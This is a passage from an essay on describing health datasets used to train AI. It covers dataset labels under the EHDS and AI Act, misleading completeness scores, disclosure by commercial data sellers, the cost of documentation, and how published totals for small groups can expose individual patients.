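| Someone stacked the two columns without changing the codes | Yes | Yes, in the label | Yes |
| Hospital B's "no" includes 400 people nobody asked | Yes | Only if the label's accuracy check finds it | Yes, if the gap matters for the system |
| Many of those people were too ill to answer | Yes | Not explicitly | Yes, if it could cause harmful bias |
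| Patients were told the answers were for their treatment | Yes | No | Only the original purpose |

The EHDS column applies to a dataset that has a label. Without a label, the catalogue would describe the dataset as a whole and might not mention smoking. The AI Act column applies to the developer of a high-risk system, who may be unable to find out what Hospital B's software did.

A simple completeness score would make the problem worse because it would count only Hospital A's 100 blanks as missing. The merged column would appear 95% complete, although the hospitals asked only 75% of the patients. Hospital A would score 90% and Hospital B 100%, even though Hospital A asked more people and recorded its gaps honestly. The label should therefore count the patients who were asked. Otherwise, hospitals will score better by filling in blanks, much as they do in NHS quality checks, which count any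 recorded ethnicity whether or not it is correct.

### Do better descriptions improve AI?

There is good evidence that existing descriptions are poor. Alderman and colleagues cite five reviews of datasets, covering eye images, skin cancer images, mammograms, COVID-19 data and clinical text. Most datasets came from a few countries, and many recorded too little about the patients to show which groups they represented. Members of the STANDING Together team led at least two of these reviews, but the 2026 review of imaging datasets mentioned earlier also found large gaps.

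In *Datasheets for Healthcare AI*, Siddik and Pandit found the same problem while looking for datasets to test their 55-field form for describing health datasets. They wanted real examples from Kaggle and Hugging Face, another site for sharing data and models, but most of the datasets they looked at lacked even basic information, so they tested the form on invented ones. They give no count, and some of the missing information may have been in related articles, which they did not search because it would have taken too long.

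None of these studies measured whether developers build better models when they have better descriptions of the datasets. The Delphi votes recorded opinions, and QUANTUM tried its tool with the people who hold data, not the people who train models on the data.

The earlier cases give mixed evidence on whether dataset descriptions help. A provenance field helped the N3C researchers explain the one-day courses of remdesivir. COVIDx came with a full list of its sources, but that did not stop others from training models on it. Descriptions seem to help people who are already looking for problems, but may do little for others.

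To measure the effect of full descriptions, researchers could give 40 teams the same merged dataset with a hidden fault, such as Hospital B's smoking codes, and include a full description for half of the teams, chosen at random. They could then count how many teams corrected the fault and test each team's model at a hospital that had supplied no training data. Giving a third group a short warning instead would show whether the full description was worth the extra paperwork.

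### Should companies that sell data disclose how they prepare it?

In *The impact of commercial health datasets on medical research and health-care algorithms*, Alberto, Alberto and colleagues (2023) argue that companies selling health data should publish their methods for cleaning and harmonising it, and that independent assessors should be able to examine the data and the process.

Their main reason is that buyers cannot correct a bias they don't know about. Many American claims databases, for instance, cover working-age people insured through large employers. A study of heart risks from diabetes drugs found inconsistent results between a commercial database and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, partly because the two covered different people and recorded different things. Outsiders also cannot check research based on a database they cannot afford.

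The IQVIA cases provide another argument for independent assessors, since the company had relied on risk assessments from within its own group.

Companies have commercial reasons to object, because harmonising records takes years of work and a competitor could copy a published set of mappings. Under the EHDS, data holders can tell the access body which parts of a dataset contain trade secrets, and the body must refuse access if it can't otherwise prevent a serious risk to those secrets. Privacy is another reason to object, because every assessor who examines individual records could misuse or leak them.

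These are better reasons to limit access to the records than to keep the methods secret. A company can reveal how it converts creatinine units without exposing any patient. ConcertAI has already published much of its method for correcting laboratory units, so readers can spot the wrong conversion factor in it. Assessors who need to see the records could work inside the company's secure environment, under a confidentiality agreement.

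The EHDS will not provide this level of disclosure. A private database that received no public funding needs a catalogue description but not a label. The label covers data dictionaries and merging, so descriptions of the commercial databases that worry Alberto and colleagues could omit most of what these researchers want to know.

### Cost, box-ticking and small groups

Writing a good description takes time that hospitals and small research teams may not have. CPME, which represents European doctors, begins its *Feedback on Commission Implementing Regulation laying down the minimum metadata elements* (2026) by noting that doctors' primary task is diagnosing and treating patients. Alderman and colleagues accept that small teams will struggle with this work and want research funders to pay for it. The EHDS lets access bodies include a data holder's preparation costs in users' fees.

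Leaving this information out also makes work for others. Someone at a hospital can look up the unit of a blood test in minutes, whereas the N3C team had to infer units for millions of results and could not do so for all of them. But the hospital does the work while other people get most of the benefit, which is a good reason for a legal duty or a payment, and for keeping the compulsory part short. For a merged dataset, I would start with the source of each record, the unit, the codes for missing values and a list of changes.

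People can complete any form without giving useful information. The contributors to the Mendeley stroke dataset, for example, filled in one field by repeating their list of columns. STANDING Together tries to avoid this by asking for a reflective statement on each item instead of a yes or no, but long statements are hard to compare, and software can't easily check them. Siddik and Pandit's form is machine-readable, so a program can reject submissions with empty fields, though it can't verify that the answers are true. Access bodies could check a random sample of labels against the data, which would give data holders a reason to be accurate without requiring staff to inspect every dataset.

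The hardest conflict is between describing small groups and protecting their privacy. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 patients has 18 ethnic categories, nine age bands and two sexes. A table of every combination has 324 cells, with an average of 31 people in each. An ethnic group that makes up 0.1% of the patients has only ten people spread over 18 cells, so many of those cells will contain one person or nobody. If everyone in the dataset has HIV, a neighbour who recognises someone from the table learns their diagnosis.

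STANDING Together recommends publishing only totals when individual details could identify or endanger someone. In some countries, for example, a record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to prison. But totals can also expose individuals once datasets are merged. Suppose Hospital A reports 12 patients from a small ethnic group, and Hospital B withholds its count because it is below ten. If the description of the merged dataset gives a total of 13, anyone can work out that Hospital B has one such patient.

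Rounding to the nearest five would turn the published figures into 10 and 15, and Hospital B's number could be anything from one to nine. People who merge datasets therefore need to check what each source has already published before releasing their own totals. The exact counts can stay in the secure environment, where approved researchers can still use them to test whether a model works for the group.
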